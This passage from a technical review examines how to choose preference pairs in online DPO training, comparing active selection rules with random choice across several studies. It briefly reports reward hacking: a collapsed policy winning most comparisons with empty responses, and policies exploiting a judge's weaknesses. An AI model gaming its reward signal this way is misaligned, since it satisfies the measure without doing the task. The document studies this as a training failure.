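Two of the paper's examples illustrate the selection rule. For a prompt asking whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative, the pair with the least ensemble disagreement is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the pair with the most is "positive" and "Neutral." For a question about an executive order, the two responses in the low-disagreement pair are also nearly identical. Selecting by ensemble disagreement can therefore avoid redundant pairs without a separate diversity rule, provided the policy still generates some responses that differ.

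This is essentially the infomax rule that underperformed in the earlier study. The changing pool may explain the difference. As the policy improves, it generates fewer poor responses, so a rule that ignores quality wastes fewer labels on them. The later study also used ten times as many networks in the ensemble and chose from 16 responses instead of 100, which could also explain the difference. Neither study tested these explanations.

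Asghari and colleagues also use different pairs for labelling and for training the policy. The judge labels the pair with the most disagreement, and that label updates the reward model. The policy then trains on that pair and on a pair made of the responses with the highest and lowest predicted rewards. For a further batch of prompts, it trains only on pairs with large predicted reward gaps, which need no new labels. Choosing pairs separately in this way may resolve a conflict in Melikidze and colleagues' results, where information-seeking pairs were useful for reward models but poor for DPO. When the policy trains only on the labelled pair, that pair has to suit both the reward model and the policy. In Asghari and colleagues' tests, updating the policy without a reward model improved on offline training, but they could not make it competitive with their online method.

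Their online training also needed a small positive constant, $\epsilon$, in the update to keep it from collapsing. If $p$ is the predicted chance that a response beats its partner, the update raises or lowers that response's log-probability in proportion to $p - 0.5 + \epsilon$. With $p = 0.70$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the better response gets +0.25 and the worse one −0.15, instead of +0.20 and −0.20. The update therefore pushes the better response's log-probability up more strongly than it pushes the worse one's down, which may counter the likelihood displacement seen with DPO. Without $\epsilon$, performance eventually dropped sharply, so a comparison of selection rules could depend on whether the run was long enough to reach the collapse.

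### Samplers for online DPO

The sampler determines which responses the policy generates, and an acquisition function chooses among responses that already exist. In *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, Shi, Zhou and Du (2024) ask which sampler makes DPO converge fastest. They assume a finite set of possible responses and exact gradients, as if the developer had unlimited labels. A pair's error is the gap between its true reward difference and its implicit reward margin.

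If both responses are sampled uniformly, the error after $T$ updates is at most $0.588^T$. With the samplers that Shi and colleagues propose, convergence is quadratic, so each update roughly squares the error. Three updates would reduce an error of 0.1 to about 0.02 at the uniform rate, and to 0.00000001 if each update squared the error exactly.

The faster sampler mixes uniform pairs with pairs of one probably good and one probably bad response, drawn in proportion to $e^{r}$ and $e^{-r}$. If $d$ is the reward difference and $p$ the chance that the first response wins, the two parts together give each pair a weight of

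$$2 + e^{d} + e^{-d} = \frac{1}{p(1-p)}.$$

A DPO update corrects a small error at a rate proportional to $p(1-p)$, so it corrects lopsided pairs more slowly than even ones. The weight cancels this factor, so one learning rate suits every pair.

Optimal design instead *multiplies* by $p(1-p)$, because labelling a lopsided pair provides little information. Its goal is to learn the most from a limited number of labels, while Shi and colleagues study how to optimise quickly when the gradient is already known. With noisy gradients, the guarantee for their samplers weakens to linear convergence, and only down to the noise level. The theorem also assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so the weights range only from 4 to about 5.1.

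Because the true reward is unknown, a second version of the sampler uses the policy's implicit reward instead. At the start of training, when every implicit reward is zero, this is the same as uniform sampling. Later it favours pairs with large implicit margins, as Muldrew and colleagues' certainty rule does, but it still includes uniformly sampled pairs. For real language models, Shi and colleagues approximate the sampler by mixing logits, the scores from which a model draws its next token. They report improvements over standard DPO of more than 7.4% on Safe-RLHF, a safety dataset, and 5.4% on a set of prompts for iterative training. Standard DPO is offline, so part of these gains may come from generating new responses rather than from how the sampler chooses them.

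## Random selection as the baseline

To measure what a selection rule contributes, a developer has to compare it with random choice from the same pool. Otherwise, part of any gain may come from fresher responses, as it may have when Shi and colleagues compared their samplers with offline DPO. Random choice can also be hard to beat. Oh and colleagues found that an uncertainty rule gave almost no benefit over random choice when modern language models were trained on their own responses, and the detailed results suggest that the rule often did worse.

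### What random choice gets right

A random batch has the same mix of prompts as the pool, apart from sampling error, so the average loss on the batch is an unbiased estimate of the average loss on the pool. A rule that prefers uncertain pairs might select too many rare requests, and the policy would then train on a mix that users don't send. Developers can sometimes correct for this by weighting each pair by the inverse of its chance of selection. This doesn't work if the rule always takes the 128 top-scoring pairs, because the other pairs have no chance of selection.

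Random batches are also fairly diverse. A batch of 128 misses a topic that makes up 5% of the pool about once in 700 batches, and a topic that makes up 2% about once in 13. Near-duplicates are common in a batch only if they are common in the pool. On the pool of six prompts, random selection uses all three labels on A, B and C one time in twenty, while the entropy rule does so every time.

Random selection uses no score, so scoring errors can't affect it. Suppose a rule scores 16 candidates and labels the best one, and the score has correlation $\rho$ with how much each label would help. If both are normally distributed, the chosen label is worth on average $1.77\rho$ standard deviations more than a random one. A correlation of 0.36 gives a gain of 0.64 standard deviations, and a negative correlation makes the rule worse than random selection. If all the labels in the pool are worth about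 the same, the standard deviation is small and even a perfect score improves little on random selection.

### Earlier comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players on human comparisons between clips of one or two seconds. They chose the clips on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed most, then repeated the experiments with clips chosen at random. They report that choosing by disagreement led to worse performance than random selection on some tasks. Collecting all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout did more harm, and some agents learned bizarre behaviour, such as keeping a game of Pong going endlessly without trying to score.

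*B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for this kind of training, compared uniform sampling with entropy, ensemble disagreement, k-center coverage and hybrid rules on a simulated four-legged robot. Over ten runs, the uncertainty rules did best, while coverage was no better than uniform sampling and took longer. With a simulated teacher that marked clips of similar quality as ties, the uncertainty rules led to better robot performance even though more of their queries ended in ties. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that entropy queries favour comparisons whose answers are the most random. The teacher that marked ties never answered at random, so it could not cause this problem, but human judges could.

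A more recent control experiment found a smaller benefit. In *LEMUR* (2026), choosing the most uncertain clips from ten times as many candidates gave a modest gain, but uniform sampling achieved most of the same return without the extra computation. Clip length mattered more than which clips the teacher saw.

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, extended the comparison with random selection to language models. They trained a reward model with 417 million parameters on human comparisons of summaries. At each step they drew 16 comparisons at random and obtained the label for the one that looked most informative. They tried three selection rules, which chose the comparison with the predicted preference closest to even, the largest disagreement in an ensemble, or the highest reward according to one randomly drawn ensemble member. Over five seeds, none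 did significantly better than random selection with 1,024 or 4,096 labels.

To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with labels drawn from a model trained on the full dataset, so they knew the true probability of every verdict. The correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its actual error was only 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42. They suspect that the members were too alike because all started from the same pretrained model. If so, pretraining, which reduces the number of labels needed, would conflict with active learning, which needs models that disagree.

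By the calculation above, though, selecting with estimates that have correlations of 0.25 to 0.36 should still yield pairs with an error 0.44 to 0.64 standard deviations above average, so the weak estimates may not be the whole explanation. Labels on high-error pairs may not have been much more useful than other labels. There was also little room for improvement, since the reward model agreed with the human labels only 62% of the time even after training on all 92,858 comparisons. Melo and colleagues later used the same Reddit comparisons and also found no benefit from disagreement alone, but they found one after adding a term that spread the labels over different prompts.

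Gleave and Irving note that testing on a fixed pool may understate the benefit of active learning, since new summaries might make more informative pairs. Online DPO generates new responses throughout training, so it is a natural setting to repeat the test.

### The test in online DPO

Oh and colleagues ran two versions of the same online DPO loop, with the same label budget at each step. In both, the current policy wrote several responses to each prompt in a batch, and the judge labelled some of the possible pairs. One version chose those pairs at random, and the other used Muldrew and colleagues' method, which filters by entropy and favours large margins.

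The policies were Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each was given one round of supervised fine-tuning on good responses, then 625 steps of online DPO in batches of 64. The prompts came from the harmlessness and helpfulness parts of Anthropic HH and from UltraFeedback, with 10,000 examples for each setting. The judges ranged from DeBERTa, an older reward model that the team expected policies to exploit, to three sizes of GPT-5, with the reward models Beaver-7B and Skywork in between.

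They measured how often the judge preferred the trained policy's responses to those of the fine-tuned model it started from. They also measured the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, to check whether the policy had lost general ability. They ran every combination with three random seeds. The table shows some of the results, with win rates in per cent, accuracy changes in percentage points, and standard deviations in brackets.

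| Setting and judge | Policy | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1 (1.2) | 66.4 (1.0) | +0.48 (0.30) | +0.71 (0.17) |
| Harmlessness, Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9 (3.2) | 61.5 (1.7) | +1.18 (0.14) | +0.29 (0.84) |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 (1.3) | 96.7 (1.4) | −5.33 (1.50) | −2.07 (0.87) |
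| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9 (19.9) | 75.9 (20.2) | −9.55 (15.90) | +0.06 (0.36) |
| Helpfulness, Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 92.5 (2.7) | 72.0 (1.9) | −1.56 (4.68) | −0.36 (0.23) |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7 (0.1) | 49.0 (0.9) | +0.09 (0.10) | +0.05 (0.03) |
| UltraFeedback, DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7 (2.0) | 43.9 (34.1) | +1.11 (0.57) | −9.42 (18.90) |
| UltraFeedback, Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 42.6 (22.4) | 61.5 (7.0) | −9.44 (15.78) | −9.50 (14.57) |

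In the full results, random choice had the higher average win rate in 17 of 27 combinations of setting, judge and policy, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. Oh and colleagues describe this as little or no benefit from active selection, but the rule they tested did worse than that description implies. By a rough calculation from the standard deviations, the two methods differ by more than three standard errors in nine of the 27 combinations, and random choice is ahead in all nine. The active rule is never ahead by more than one and a half standard errors. Standard errors based on three runs are unreliable, so one or two of the nine differences may be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain all nine.

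### Runs that collapsed

Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.55 points of accuracy with random pairs, probably because one run collapsed while the other two barely changed. Changes of −0.4, −0.4 and −27.9 would give almost exactly the reported average and standard deviation.

Oh and colleagues describe such a collapse for the same policy and judge. The average response shrank from 206 characters to 97 after 100 steps and to 4 after 300. From step 500 on, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the win rate was above 70%. In another failed run, with Llama-3.2-3B and DeBERTa, the policy answered a question about naphthalene with a remark about an election.

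They suggest that the active rule may make training more stable by filtering out the pairs that lead to collapse. The harmlessness results fit this, since three combinations appear to include a collapsed run under random choice and none do under active selection. On UltraFeedback, however, three combinations appear to include one under each method. If each of these combinations includes one collapsed run, random choice had six in 81 runs and active selection had three in 81, a difference that could easily be chance.

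These collapses occurred only with reward models as judges, not with GPT-5. A better judge or a check for empty responses seems a more promising way to prevent them than an acquisition function.

### Evaluation by the same judge

For Qwen3-1.7B on harmlessness, random and active selection scored within 1.2 points of each other when the judge was a reward model (Beaver, DeBERTa or Skywork). With GPT-5-mini as the judge, random selection was 18.7 points ahead. A team using only one of these judges could have reported either a tie or a clear loss for active selection, depending on which one it used.

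Part of the difficulty is that switching the judge from Skywork to GPT-5-mini changed both what the policy learned and how the team scored it. Oh and colleagues say in their method description that a separate judge evaluates the trained policies, but according to their experimental setup, the judge that supplied the labels also computed the win rate. Scoring every trained policy with every judge would separate the two effects without further training.

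Using the same judge for both gives the two methods the same advantage, so it does not automatically favour random choice. But it benefits whichever method exploits the judge's weaknesses faster. With DeBERTa, random choice gave Qwen3-1.7B a slightly higher win rate but a larger loss of benchmark accuracy, so it is unclear which policy was better. With GPT-5-mini on harmlessness, random choice had a higher win rate for all three small policies, but active selection gave better benchmark changes, by 0.2 to 1.1 points.

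Another problem with the Beaver results is that a policy trained on this reward model's labels in the harmlessness setting may not have been learning harmlessness. Oh and colleagues use the model to score safety, but *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model to score helpfulness.

### Whether strong models explain the result

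Oh and colleagues suggest that careful selection can add little because the current policy's responses already make informative pairs and strong pretrained models need little steering. They did not test any part of this explanation separately.

Selection can help even if the pool is informative on average. Suppose every label in one pool provides 0.30 nats of information, while in another pool half the labels provide 0.05 and half provide 0.55. Both pools have the same average, but a perfect selection rule would do no better than random selection in the first and would nearly double the information per label in the second. The explanation therefore holds only if the pairs are about *equally* informative. The exploration experiments suggest that they often aren't, since rules based on ensembles needed far fewer labels than random selection when choosing among one model's own responses.

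The pool can also lose its variety during a run. Once Gemma-2B wrote only empty responses, the two responses in every pair were identical. On-policy responses are not always the best source of pairs, either. Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* that alignment passes through stages that benefit from different kinds of data, and they support this with experiments on five models.

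The small policies seem to have had a lot of room to improve. With GPT-5-mini as the judge on harmlessness, training on random pairs raised Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B to win rates of about 85% against their own starting points. Qwen2.5-7B reached only 53 to 58% with random pairs, which better fits the explanation that strong pretraining leaves little to change. But the team trained it with a fifth of the learning rate used with the reward models, so the smaller change may not be due to stronger pretraining.

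Other work gives the idea some support. Lin and colleagues found smaller differences between selection rules with larger models, and *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* reports the same for the certainty rule. A direct test would train weakly and strongly pretrained models of the same size with the same recipe, and check whether selection helps the strongly pretrained models less. It should also measure how well the rule's scores predict the value of a label, because pretraining could either make selection less necessary or, as Gleave and Irving suspect, make the uncertainty estimates worse. If the estimates are worse, a better estimation method might fix the problem.

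Active selection lost to random selection by 18.7 points. A loss that large means that the rule tends to choose pairs that are worse than average, or prompts that prepare the policy poorly for the test. If all pairs were equally useful, or if the scores were pure noise, the two methods should have tied.

### What one rule can show

This rule probably chooses poorly in a long training run. Muldrew and colleagues tested large margins with at most 768 labels, whereas Oh and colleagues' 625 steps used about 10,000, if each labelled pair serves for four updates as the listed settings suggest. Yang and colleagues found that large margins did worse than random choice for a policy that had already trained on that many examples. The main justification for the rule is that it finds confident mistakes early in training, and Oh and colleagues may have tested it too late for that to apply.

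They also changed how both prompts and pairs were chosen, so either the entropy filter or the large margins could have caused the loss. Running the loop once with high-entropy prompts and random pairs, and once with random prompts and large-margin pairs, would show which one did.

*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) tested prompt selection and response selection separately on film reviews. One experiment generated two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, then chose 175 prompts whose responses would be compared. Another fixed 175 prompts and chose which responses to compare. On Anthropic HH, the paper's selection rule, based on optimal design, beat the benchmark rule at every label budget and sampling temperature reported. The starting policy generated the responses in the film-review experiments, so those experiments did not test a response pool that changes during training.

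Three seeds are also too few to detect modest gains. With a standard deviation of 2.5 points, which is fairly typical of the runs that did not collapse, the true difference must be nearly 8 points for a standard test to detect it four times in five. Muldrew and colleagues reported improvements of 1 to 6 points. Detecting a 3-point difference with the same reliability would take about a dozen runs of each method. The results show that the rule sometimes does much worse than random choice, but they do not rule out a small benefit in the combinations where the two look equal.

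Oh and colleagues also report win rates only at the end of training. Active learning is meant to reach a given win rate with fewer labels, and two methods can have the same final win rate even if one reached it with half as many labels. Comparing win rates after 500, 1,000 and 2,000 labels would test for this more directly.

They acknowledge that they tested only one active method, on models of up to 7 billion parameters. They name diversity rules, hybrids and curriculum-style schedules as untested alternatives, including coreset selection, ProbCover, BADGE and Uncertainty Herding. Bae, a member of the team, developed Uncertainty Herding with other colleagues, so they probably left it out because of the limited resources they mention.

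### A later test with several objectives

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of this study. The closest later test comes from Vu and colleagues, who trained three models of 3 to 9 billion parameters on several objectives at once, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. In each of six rounds, the current policy generated three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, giving 3,000 candidate pairs. Each method could request 300 labels per round, each covering one pair under one objective.

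Their own method, OGC-DPO, scores each combination of pair and objective by

$$|q - p_k| \times \text{novelty}.$$

Here $q$ is the policy's implied chance that the first response wins, and $p_k$ is the chance predicted by a separate estimator trained on labels for objective $k$. The first factor is 0.40 if $q$ is 0.50 and $p_k$ is 0.90, and zero if both are 0.90 or both are 0.50. The novelty factor, like the score in ActiveDPO, is large when the pair's gradient points in a direction that earlier labels have not covered. The rule therefore favours pairs for which the estimator's prediction differs from the policy's, which is close to what the research on quality gaps suggested.

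The table gives the average reward assigned by the models that also supplied the labels. The scales differ between datasets, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Dataset (objectives) | Policy | Random | ActiveDPO | APO | OGC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF (2) | Qwen3.5-9B | 9.37 | 8.56 | 8.61 | 10.72 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (2) | Llama-3.2-3B | 8.27 | 5.46 | 7.87 | 8.71 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (2) | Gemma-3-4B | 9.42 | 9.31 | 8.98 | 9.66 |
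| UltraFeedback (4) | Qwen3.5-9B | 79.69 | 79.63 | 79.80 | 80.01 |
| UltraFeedback (4) | Llama-3.2-3B | 78.05 | 77.97 | 78.60 | 78.70 |
| UltraFeedback (4) | Gemma-3-4B | 75.22 | 75.10 | 75.20 | 75.46 |
| HelpSteer (5) | Qwen3.5-9B | 69.46 | 69.41 | 69.45 | 69.55 |
| HelpSteer (5) | Llama-3.2-3B | 69.38 | 69.38 | 69.44 | 69.67 |
| HelpSteer (5) | Gemma-3-4B | 67.86 | 67.90 | 67.92 | 67.97 |

In Vu and colleagues' comparison, random choice beat ActiveDPO in seven of the nine rows and APO in five. Lin and colleagues, who developed ActiveDPO, had reported consistent gains over random choice, but the two tests used labels differently. ActiveDPO and APO choose whole pairs, and Vu and colleagues count one label per objective for each pair, so 300 labels cover 150 pairs with two objectives and 60 with five. Random choice spreads the same 300 labels over nearly 300 pairs. Some of its advantage may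 therefore come from covering more pairs.

OGC-DPO beat random choice in every row, even though all the responses were on-policy and one of the policies was a recent 9-billion-parameter model. This is evidence, though not very strong, against the general claim that selection does little for strong models on their own responses. On HelpSteer the gains over random choice were only 0.09 to 0.29, and the reported standard deviations come from three evaluation seeds, so they may not reflect variation between training runs. With GPT-4o as a separate evaluator, OGC-DPO had the highest win rate in six of the nine comparisons, which suggests that it did more than exploit the reward models.

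### When selection pays for itself

The twentyfold slowdown that Oh and colleagues measured adds 172 seconds per cycle on one H200 graphics processor, or 2.7 seconds per label if each cycle collects 64 labels. At an assumed rental price of $4 an hour, the extra time costs about 0.3 cents per label.

Let $c$ be the price of a label, $s$ the cost of selecting it, and $f$ the share of labels that the active rule needs to match random choice. Selection saves money if

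$$f\,(c+s) < c, \qquad \text{or} \qquad f < \frac{c}{c+s}.$$

If human labels cost $1 each, the selection rule pays for itself by saving 0.3% of them. With an automatic judge that costs a tenth of a cent per verdict, the rule would have to cut the number of labels by three quarters to break even. It saved no measurable number of labels in these experiments, so it would not have been worth using at any label price.

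The apparent overhead of a selection method also depends on how much work is counted as part of random selection. Vu and colleagues consider the overhead of selection small next to that of generation and training, but they generate the full pool of candidates for every method. A developer who wanted only random pairs could skip most of that generation.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

In online training, the pools diverge after the first update, even if both methods start from the same policy. To isolate the effect of selection, a developer can pause training, generate one pool and have the judge label all of it. Each rule then picks a batch from that pool, and a separate copy of the policy trains on each batch. Any difference beyond the variation between seeds comes from the batches. Repeating this at several points in training would show whether a rule such as selecting large margins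 helps early and hurts later. The developer still needs full training runs, because a small advantage in one round can grow or disappear once each policy generates its own pool.

All the methods should start from the same weights and use the same loss, learning rate and number of updates. They should also get the same amount of tuning, but ActiveUltraFeedback tuned its active rules and random choice by different amounts. If a rule selects both prompts and pairs, the comparison should include versions that select only prompts or only pairs.

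The label budget has to include every label a method uses, including those for training an uncertainty model, choosing settings and deciding when to stop. Vu and colleagues count OGC-DPO's random first round against its budget, but Melo and colleagues leave their validation labels out of theirs. Computing time should be reported separately, ideally with a second random baseline that uses the same computing time for something else, such as labelling more pairs when the judge is cheap.

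The test prompts should follow the distribution the developer cares about, and at least one evaluator should have had no part in the labelling. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) is a useful model in some of these respects. It compares acquisition rules with everything else held fixed, repeats the comparison across 17 judges, 15 label budgets and 15 splits of the data, and finds that the gains differ from judge to judge. Testing that many budgets shows how many labels each rule needs to reach the same result, which a single score at the end of training does not show.
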